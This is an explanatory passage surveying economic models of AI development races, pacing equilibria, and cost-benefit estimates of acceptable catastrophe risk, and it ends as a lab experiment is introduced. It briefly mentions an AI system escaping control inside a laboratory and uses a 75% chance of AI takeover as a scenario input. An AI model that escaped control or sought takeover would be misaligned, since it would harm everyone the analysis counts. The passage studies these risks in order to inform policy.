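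In September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyzes when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, the highest capability AI can have without danger, advances at a fraction *g* of a firm's top speed. If the more capable firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, a yearly chance of disaster given that none has happened yet. A disaster is anything that permanently ends both firms' profits.

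A firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits at a rate of *α* a year, and its rival's lowers them at a rate of *β*. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If *g* is 0.5 and both keep to the safety threshold, their profits grow by only 5% but they face no hazard. Racing therefore buys an extra 5% of growth each year. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the two firms together gain from pacing once it exceeds:

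$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%\text{ a year}$$

If the firms discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing is worth 10 times its current annual profit to each firm. Racing is worth 12.5 times that profit if the hazard is 3% and 7.7 times if it is 8%.

Fudenberg and Koh find that whether each firm will actually pace depends on the hazard. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is the only equilibrium. Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is the only equilibrium. In the example, these cut-offs are 5% and 15% a year.

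Pacing can be an equilibrium only above 5%, the same point at which the pair starts to gain from it. A firm can always get the racing payoff by racing, so it won't keep to a slower pace that is worth less. Above 5%, pacing can last because a firm that sped up would lose its rival's restraint.

The upper cut-off depends on what a firm can achieve alone. If a firm is level with a rival that keeps racing, slowing down doesn't reduce the hazard, because the rival still goes above the threshold. But a firm that is ahead can remove the hazard until its rival catches up by slowing to the threshold's pace. If it slows for a year, it loses half a year's progress, worth about 15% of its profits, so it slows only if the hazard is above 15%.

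These cut-offs are high because the firms count only their own lost profits. A hazard of 4% a year adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years, yet the firms in the example couldn't sustain pacing at that hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also counted some of society's losses. Faster safety research also helps, because the firms give up less growth while waiting for it. If *g* were 0.8, the cut-offs would fall to 2% and 6%.

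Pacing also has to begin early enough. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms give up growth while still facing the hazard. At a hazard of 8%, the two firms would pause together only if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years; otherwise, they would rather keep racing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond to cheating only after noticing it. In a version of the model with hidden capabilities, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed delay. In the meantime, the rival can build a lead that it will keep even if the firm then races too.

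With the same numbers as before, pacing can survive a delay of up to about a year if the hazard is 6%, and about three years if it is 8%. Above 15%, pacing can survive any delay, because racing isn't worth the danger even if nobody retaliates. Shared danger can therefore compensate for poor information, but only when the danger is great.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay by reporting on their undeployed systems. Their model assumes that such systems bring neither profit nor danger until deployment. If a system could escape control inside the laboratory, the rival would face the danger before it knew there was anything to respond to. (Whether governments can verify one another's restraint is part of the later discussion of treaties.)

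### Which assumptions decide the answer

The prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow a race if each actor expects its rival to keep racing regardless and can't lower the total danger by holding back. Tan assumes both, and so finds that the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of each actor's decision. If actors also believe they are safer than their rivals, a worse catastrophe gives them a reason to go faster.

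The prospect of a shared catastrophe gives an actor a reason to stop racing if its rival would stop too. In a stag hunt, it makes mutual restraint stable and reduces how much each actor must trust the other to stop. In repeated races, actors must also be able to see what their rivals are doing and respond in time. Mutual racing remains possible unless an actor's own restraint lowers the danger even while its rival races. Restraint has this effect for a pausing state in Roussel and colleagues' model and for the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's.

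A race can change from one kind to another. A leader with a two-year advantage can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, but if its lead shrinks to a few weeks, it may gain nothing by slowing unless its rival does the same.

All these conditions for restraint depend on what the competitors themselves stand to lose. In the essay's example, each side loses 9 in a catastrophe, and mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of 10%. If the rest of the world also lost 180, that threshold would still be 10%.

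## Simulations of how much excess risk comes from uncounted harm and how much from rivalry

In the models so far, developers take too much risk mainly because they ignore much of the harm a catastrophe would do to others and because they want to beat their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November 2026 by the economist Li Gan, calculates how much each reason contributes in one scenario. Three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a limit on development that binds every competitor equally, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. In the main calculation, rivalry explains most of the difference, but its share depends on how dangerous AI is and on which reason is calculated first.

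### What a month of delay is worth

The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the racing scenario, each laboratory spends 50% of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) on research into stronger systems, 5% on safety research and 45% on services for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this assumed split with figures from Anthropic. There, paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of compute spending, and safety took about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026.

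Compute doubles every six months. Better AI systems also speed up research, so by the end the same compute achieves ten times as much. But quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that halves the share of its compute spent on research therefore finishes about four months later.

In the model, running a powerful system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each advance. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. Each month of research cuts all later risk by about 8%, so a year cuts it by 64%.

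Delay lets the laboratories learn more before they reach the most dangerous systems, but it also keeps existing systems running for longer. To compare these effects, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a 75% risk means *H* is 1.39. At the racing speed, one more month lowers *H* by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction of about 0.083 is the "value of a month", *V*, usually written as 8.3%. The extra month would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

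Each extra month of delay is worth less to the laboratories than the one before, because what they have already learned has removed much of the danger. They keep slowing down until another month is no longer worth what they lose by waiting.

### When a laboratory will wait

If there is no catastrophe, each of the three laboratories receives a basic payoff, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all three with nothing, so a delay that raises the chance of survival by 8.3% (from 25% to about 27%) also raises expected payoffs by 8.3%. But later payoffs are worth less to the laboratories, which discount them by 3% a year, or 0.25% a month.

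If a common rule makes all three laboratories wait a month, none loses ground to a rival, so each loses only 0.25% and gains the full value of the month. The best rule for the laboratories together therefore delays development until the value of another month falls to 0.25%.

A laboratory that waits alone makes only its own research safer, and that research accounts for a third of the total danger. The laboratory gains only a third of *V* and ignores the other two-thirds of the benefit, which goes to its rivals, so it waits only if *V* is at least 0.75%.

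Waiting alone also makes the laboratory less likely to win the prize. In the model, a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 7.5%. Falling a month behind two equally matched rivals cuts its chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%, which lowers its expected payoff by about 2.5%. With discounting, the total loss is 2.75%, so the laboratory waits only if *V* is at least three times that, or about 8.3%.

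For *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a head-start advantage *κ* and a prize that makes up a fraction *π* of the industry's total payoff, the conditions for waiting are:

$$\text{Common rule: } V \ge r$$

$$\text{Separate choices, no reward for speed: } V \ge Nr$$

$$\text{Race for the prize: } V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 7.5% and *π* is one half. The table also includes laboratories that race for the prize but count all the harm their own research would do to the other two.

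| What the laboratories do | Value of a month at which they stop slowing | Compute spent on research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize and ignore harm to one another | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race for the prize but count harm to one another | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Ignore harm to one another, with no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
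| Follow a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% can be enough to finish development because compute doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the laboratories owned at the start. This outcome assumes that compute keeps growing at that rate for nearly six years while the laboratories use hardly any of it for research. A common rule that could delay development by at most 12 months would leave a 47% risk.

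### Why the order of removal matters

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If the first step is to remove the reward for speed, risk falls from 75% to 12%. This closes 63 of the 69 points, so rivalry accounts for 91% of the gap.

If the laboratories instead begin by counting the harm they do to one another, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the reward for speed then cuts it to 6%, so rivalry accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Rivalry's share averages 65% across the two orders.

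Each cause makes the other worse, so their effects don't simply add up. Rivalry raises what a laboratory loses by waiting a month from 0.25% to 2.75%, a factor of 11. A laboratory that ignores harm to the others counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, which triples the value a month must have to make waiting worthwhile. Removing either cause therefore removes most of their combined damage, and most of the reduction is attributed to whichever is removed first. Neither order is more correct, so the 91% figure on its own exaggerates how well the model separates the two causes.

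Rivalry matters less in a version with a 25% risk at full speed. It accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, or 44% on average. This is because Gan assumes the same racing speed in both versions and adjusts the advantage of a head start to explain that speed. When AI is less dangerous, the value of a month at that speed is only 1.7%. Discounting and ignored harm still account for 0.75 percentage points of this, leaving only about 1 point for rivalry to explain, compared with 7.5 in the main version. The whole gap also shrinks from 69 points to 21.

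### What different policies achieve

If one laboratory alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. The rivals slow a little because each now has about an even chance of the prize and so has less to gain from a further lead. If the prize were small compared with the basic payoff, a modest slowdown by one laboratory would make its rivals speed up.

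In the model, no laboratory volunteers to be careful alone because its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even though the world would be safer. Its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1%, while its rivals' expected payoffs would more than double. Under the common rule, the expected payoffs of all three laboratories would more than triple.

Adding laboratories makes each one race harder. With two, the research share is 11% and the risk is 53%. With four, a laboratory would wait only if a month were worth 10.6%. No month is worth that much, so all four put everything except the 5% for safety into research, and the risk is 81%. Each laboratory keeps its own compute however many rivals it has, unlike the firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each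 laboratory added its own danger, some might slow down as others joined, but the total risk would still rise in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five.

More safety spending makes delay less valuable, so laboratories speed up, which offsets some of the reduction in risk. If every laboratory had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, they would put the other 75% into research and the risk would be 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would bring the risk down to about 4%. Similarly, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody sped up, but because the laboratories do speed up, it falls only to 66%.

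In the model, publishing all research findings immediately would slow the laboratories as much as the common rule does. If every discovery reached all three at once, none could get ahead, so working faster would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also bring everyone's finishing date forward and raise the shared danger in the same proportion, so each would weigh an earlier finish against the added danger as the common rule does. In practice, a laboratory could delay publication or keep its best work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever it published. The result shows what removes the incentive to race, but it is a weak argument for publishing dangerous research.

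In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that some domestic limits on AI development raise the risk for the whole world if a foreign rival keeps racing.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and every laboratory would still gain as much from getting ahead. This prediction follows almost directly from the assumption that the laboratories already know how dangerous their systems are. An audit that revealed an unexpected danger might persuade a laboratory to slow down for its own sake, but the model can't represent that. Even without slowing the race, the audits could reduce risk by increasing safety spending or making it more effective, within the limits above.

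### Where the numbers come from

The 18-month period, the 75% risk and the number of laboratories come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives the figures "for the sake of example". The 75% is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Nobody has estimated that chance from data, and the simulation can't provide evidence for it.

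The assumed benefit of delay also comes from that example. The group guesses that independent assessment and a cap on each company's risk would reduce the danger to about 40%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured this productivity. If safety research produced no lasting protection, delay would only keep existing systems running for longer, and laboratories would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

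The calculation also assumes a racing speed, with laboratories spending half their compute on research, and then sets the advantage of a head start so that this is their best choice. It therefore attributes to rivalry any haste that discounting and ignored harm don't explain, including any that comes from other causes, such as impatient investors or the excitement of the work.

Laboratories might also hurry because they think AI is safer than the scenario supposes. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and ignored harm are enough to explain the assumed speed without any rivalry. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10% for AI catastrophe. A laboratory that believed such a figure would move at least as fast as the model assumes, even with no prize for speed. This seems a more serious objection than the uncertainty about the 75%, because the division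 between the two causes depends on what the laboratories believe as well as on what is true.

Some of the other assumptions matter less. Doubling the period from 18 months to 36 raises rivalry's average share from 65% to 69%. If the prize is half as large a fraction of the industry's payoff, the laboratories race less and the risk is 49%, but removing rivalry first still closes 86% of the gap. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no advantage from a head start can explain the assumed speed.

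Each laboratory also chooses one research share for the whole period and can't respond to what the others do. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms could respond to one another, and they chose pacing whenever the hazard exceeded 15% a year. A 75% risk over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92% a year. The comparison is rough because most of the hazard here comes in the last three months, but it suggests that laboratories might not race for the whole period if they knew the danger was this high and could watch one another.

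The payoffs also leave out revenue from customers. When there are four competitors, laboratories in the model stop serving customers entirely, but real companies need that revenue to pay for their compute. The paper has a single author and is new, so other economists have had little time to check its results.

### The common rule and the world's optimum

The common rule maximises what the laboratories expect to receive. It leaves out everyone else's losses, which are the largest part of the uncounted harm in the basic model. These laboratories ignore only the harm they do to one another.

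Rivalry looks less important when the rest of the world's losses are included. A laboratory in the race gives up 2.75% of its own expected payoff by waiting a month. If the total loss from a catastrophe is *M* times its own, and it counted all of that loss, it would wait whenever *V* was at least 8.3%/*M*. With *M* equal to 3, for the three laboratories, this gives the 2.75% in the table. If *M* were 33, the laboratory would voluntarily choose the common rule's pace, even while competing for the prize. For the $1 trillion company in the earlier liability example, *M* is 100. Making the laboratory count all the harm before removing rivalry would then close nearly the whole gap, and rivalry's average share would be below half even with a 75% risk.

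Whether the world should go faster or slower than the common rule is less clear, because outsiders would also gain from AI. Suppose a month of delay destroys a fraction *ρ* of AI's benefits, and those benefits are a fraction *a* of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. The world should then wait another month if:

$$V \ge a\rho$$

For the laboratories, *a* is 1, since they lose only their future payoffs in a catastrophe, and *ρ* is the discount rate of 0.25%. A catastrophe would also destroy the lives and wealth that people already have. If these were worth nine times as much as AI's benefits, *a* would be 0.1 and the world should wait until another month of waiting was worth only 0.025%. The best pace would then be slower than 69 months, though slowing down further could remove at most another 6 percentage points of risk.

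But delay may harm the world more than it harms the laboratories. People who die while waiting for a cure lose its benefit for good. If each month of delay destroyed 1% of everything at stake, the world should stop slowing down once another month gained only 1%, and the best level of risk in the 75% scenario would be a little over 12%. The full racing speed would be best only if a year's delay destroyed more than 60% of everything at stake.

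That figure falls quickly as AI becomes less dangerous. With a 25% risk at full speed, racing would be best for the world if a year's delay destroyed nearly a fifth of everything at stake. At a risk of about 4%, a month's delay is worth only 0.25%, so even the common rule would let laboratories spend half their compute on research.

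## Cost-benefit estimates of the best level of risk for the world

A laboratory that runs a 5% risk of catastrophe could be taking too much or too little risk, depending on whether the best level for the world is, say, 0.1% or 20%. The models discussed so far compare what an actor would choose with what is best for the world, but they take the size of the world's gains and losses as given. Published cost-benefit estimates of the acceptable risk range from under 1% to almost 100%, and most of them define catastrophe as human extinction.

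### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how long a society should use a technology that makes it rich but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% figure. The growth rate is five times the American average of the past 150 years.

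A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption per person. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the society should start. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the society should never start.

As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because a 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 10% of a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and the society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and runs a 33% risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling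 is worth half as much as the last, and the society stops after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk.

In a second model, the society decides only once and the whole risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Suppose AI would bring unlimited wealth immediately but would not lengthen lives. If *γ* is above 1, the highest acceptable risk is:

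$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)v}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)g/r}$$

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption (6), *g* is ordinary growth (2%) and *r* is the discount rate on future years, including the effect of deaths (2%). When *γ* is 2, the first fraction is 1/7. On a scale where life today is worth 6, even unlimited wealth would raise its value only to 7, and so would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. The second fraction is 1/2, because ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting. The acceptable risk is therefore 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.

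The table gives Jones's cut-offs, including cases where AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, doubled lifespans | Unlimited wealth, same lifespans | Unlimited wealth, doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

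Jones finds the results for a *γ* of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify almost any risk in return for unlimited wealth. Economists often use higher values. At a *γ* of 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies a risk of about 2% to 7%.

### Why longer lives matter so much

Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to the 1% death rate, so the future is worth 50 years of life at today's standard of living. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67 years. A 25% risk of extinction would bring it back to 50, so longer lives justify a risk of up to 25% even if AI doesn't raise consumption. Longer lives therefore account for most of each cut-off in the table, which range from 26% to 30%.

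This argument assumes that people would live longer only if someone built the dangerous system. If medical AI that posed no risk of extinction could halve the death rate by itself, the dangerous system would add only wealth. With *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk would then fall from 30% to 6%. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether safer systems could do most of the medical research, which Jones's calculation doesn't address.

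He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so his cut-offs apply only once further delay would no longer reduce the risk.

### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and calculates how much society should spend on making it safer. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, that is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

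In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Counting only people alive today, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

None of these inputs is known with any confidence, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The initial risk, for example, varied between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones gave modest weight to future generations, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of simulations with zero spending fell to 15%. When he instead let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average was 20.7% and the share with zero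 spending was 13%.

These percentages look too high. Jones values removing all the removable risk in the baseline case at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP. The January 2025 draft appears to count only one year of the cost. If all ten years count, the best spending in the baseline case is zero, and it stays zero until the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, society should spend about 8% of GDP a year. Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is several times the baseline's 1%, though some surveys of AI researchers report risks that high.

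The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on this part of the model. Even with full accounting, cheap measures that substantially reduce the risk would be worth buying.

### What a government owes its own citizens

A government that cares only about its own living citizens could still want much less risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

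One cost-benefit estimate starts from figures by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe killed five of every nine people, an American's risk of dying in one over the next decade would be about 1%, which is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for more than half of the 1%.

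Suppose the US government could pay $1 trillion for a measure that cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. If each life is valued at $10 million, the measure would be worth $10,000 to each of 300 million Americans, or $3 trillion in total. A government that refused to pay would be failing its own citizens, and it would not need a treaty to correct the mistake.

If the same money cut the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, the measure would be worth $0.6 trillion to Americans, so a government that counted only them would refuse it. But the measure would be worth $3.2 trillion to humanity if lives were valued at an average of $2 million worldwide. Only the refusal of this second measure results from an international externality. A country that neglects both measures takes too much risk partly because it ignores the effects on foreigners and partly because its government serves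 its own people badly.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on present citizens' interests would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future people. They consider the second policy democratically unacceptable because it would impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk. Their probabilities are judgements, as they acknowledge, but the first measure in the example would still pass the cost-benefit test if it reduced the risk by only a third as much as expected.

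### The deaths that delay would not prevent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the best-known case for accepting a high risk. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. His calculations count only people alive now.

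Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% would be acceptable. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

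The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. If people can wait while safety research reduces the danger, the best level of risk is usually much lower. Bostrom's assumptions imply that they should wait until the risk falls to:

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0}$$

Here *m*₀ is today's death rate of 2.5% a year, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%) and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *k* is 0.105 and *P*\* is 19%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would lose their chance of a very long life by dying during the year.

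The table combines this formula with the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait from 50% if future years are discounted by 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
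| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The best level of risk for people alive today ranges from 1% to 69%, depending on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Discounting the future usually lengthens the best wait before launch, because it reduces the value of the centuries that people might gain. But if life after a successful launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

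Bostrom expects safety research to work fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, this research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is about 1.3 years. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it widely. Developers could shorten or lengthen the pause depending on how well the system does in tests.

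This plan requires someone to leave an extremely valuable system unused for more than a year. In the race models, developers find that hardest when a rival is close behind. Bostrom notes that leads are now only a few months, and that government pauses could fail too, for example by driving work into secret programmes or by becoming permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

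People of different ages would also choose different levels of risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under the formula someone with ten years left would stop waiting when it reaches 48%, but someone with 60 years left would wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom adds that the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain, so a planner who gives them priority should launch sooner.

### Waiting to learn

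Waiting can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can adopt a new technology in some sectors before others. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A disaster in this sense includes harms such as widespread disinformation and need not threaten human survival.

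An example with invented numbers shows why adoption should be gradual. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology has such a flaw, and that a flaw would have a 10% chance each year of coming to light. A sector would gain 2 units a year by adopting the technology, but if the flaw appeared, there would be a 50% chance that the sector could not switch back and would lose 300 units. The expected loss is 20% × 10% × 50% × 300, or 3 units a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. After five years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw falls to about 13% and the expected loss to just under 2 units a year, so the sector should adopt. A sector that could lose only 100 units should adopt immediately.

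A firm that would bear only a third of the 300 would also adopt immediately, five years earlier than is best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman find that, in general, firms can adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm.

They also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if someone misuses it, and when the benefits keep growing quickly, a short delay loses little of their total value. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster is large and grows with the technology's capabilities.

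One model assumes that society learns just as quickly whether many sectors adopt the technology or none do. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* finds that if people instead discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. That is a good reason to release a chatbot and see what goes wrong, but not to release a system that might cause extinction, because nobody would survive to use what they had learned. Experience with weaker systems helps only if the dangerous ones fail in similar ways.

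### Future generations and other dangers

Counting future people greatly changes Bostrom's calculation. Each year, an individual has a 2.5% chance of dying, but humanity is much less likely to die out. If humanity could last another million years, it would lose 0.01% of that time by delaying AI for a century and all of it by going extinct.

Delay would still be dangerous if AI could prevent other catastrophes. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war total about 0.08% a year. Suppose that either catastrophe would end humanity, that AI would remove both dangers, and that safety research cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would replace *m*₀ with 0.08% and *m*₁ with zero, and would wait until the AI risk fell to 0.8%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 31 years, compared with eight months when only living people count. This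 example exaggerates the need to hurry, since humanity could recover from most nuclear wars.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) studies the same choice between AI risk and other dangers. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. In the example above, people who will soon die anyway have much more reason to hurry than humanity does.

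More surprisingly, Jones finds that giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited wealth, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The increase occurs partly because he keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a 50% risk, because twice as many people are alive at any time.

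Both results depend on the world having room for the extra people. If it could support only 10 billion at once, longer lives would mean fewer births and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who valued every year equally would then accept almost no risk of extinction to lengthen lives.

### The limits of statistical lives

The value of a statistical life is based on small risks and becomes unreliable for large ones. On Jones's scale with *γ* at 2, a person would give up 5.7% of consumption for the rest of their life to avoid a 1% risk of death. For a 50% risk, the scale gives 75%, whereas multiplying 5.7% by 50 gives an impossible 285%.

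Asking what people would need to be paid to accept a large risk, rather than what they would pay to avoid it, gives a very different answer. On the same scale, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 1 in 7 risk of death, so no amount of money would persuade someone to accept a 50% risk. The two questions give similar answers when the risk is small, but for an extinction risk of 20% or more, the choice between them can decide whether the project passes a cost-benefit test. Asking what people would pay to avoid the risk treats developers as entitled to impose it unless others pay them to stop, while asking what people would need to be paid treats everyone else as entitled to refuse.

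These methods also treat extinction as many separate deaths. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people would consider extinction much worse. If 10% of people died, the survivors could mourn them, raise their children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges that treating extinction as worse could lower the cut-offs.

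Bostrom's 97% figure has the same problem. Suppose a system were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now, so the system would pass the life-expectancy test, but almost nobody would accept it. Average life expectancy therefore can't be the only test, though Bostrom may still be right to count the deaths that AI might prevent.

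### What moves the optimum and what widens the gap

Most of these considerations raise or lower the best level of risk for every country at once. If *γ* is 3 instead of 2, for instance, both individual governments and the world as a whole should be more cautious. The gap between national and global choices depends on how the benefits and harms are divided among countries.

Governments will each accept less risk if they count their own countries' future citizens. If they ignore future people, they will all take more risk than a planner who counted them would. Even a single world government might ignore future people, since only living people would elect it, so a treaty that only made countries count one another's living citizens would not correct this.

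If AI prevents other catastrophes, countries would share that benefit in much the same proportions as they would share the harm from an AI catastrophe. The benefit therefore raises the acceptable level of risk and brings the level each country would choose closer to what is best for the world. Life-extending treatments have the same effect if everyone gets them. If only the country that builds the AI gets them, that country has a strong reason to take a risk that the rest of the world should refuse.

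If poor countries share the gains from AI, a rich country may even accept less risk than is best for the world. Suppose a fifth of the world's people live in a rich country with American levels of consumption, and everyone else consumes 30% as much. With *γ* at 2 and AI that brings unlimited wealth without lengthening lives, the rich country would accept a 7.1% risk if it considered only its own citizens. People elsewhere would accept 24% if they shared the wealth. A planner who added up everyone's well-being would accept about 20% if the whole world shared the wealth, so the rich country would be too cautious. If the rich country kept all the wealth, the planner would accept only 1.8%, and the rich country would accept about four times as much risk as is best for the world.

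## Laboratory experiments on racing and shared risk

Players in a race model cut corners because the incentives reward it, but real people may be more cautious or more trusting. Experimenters can test this by paying volunteers according to similar incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a race between two imaginary companies. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

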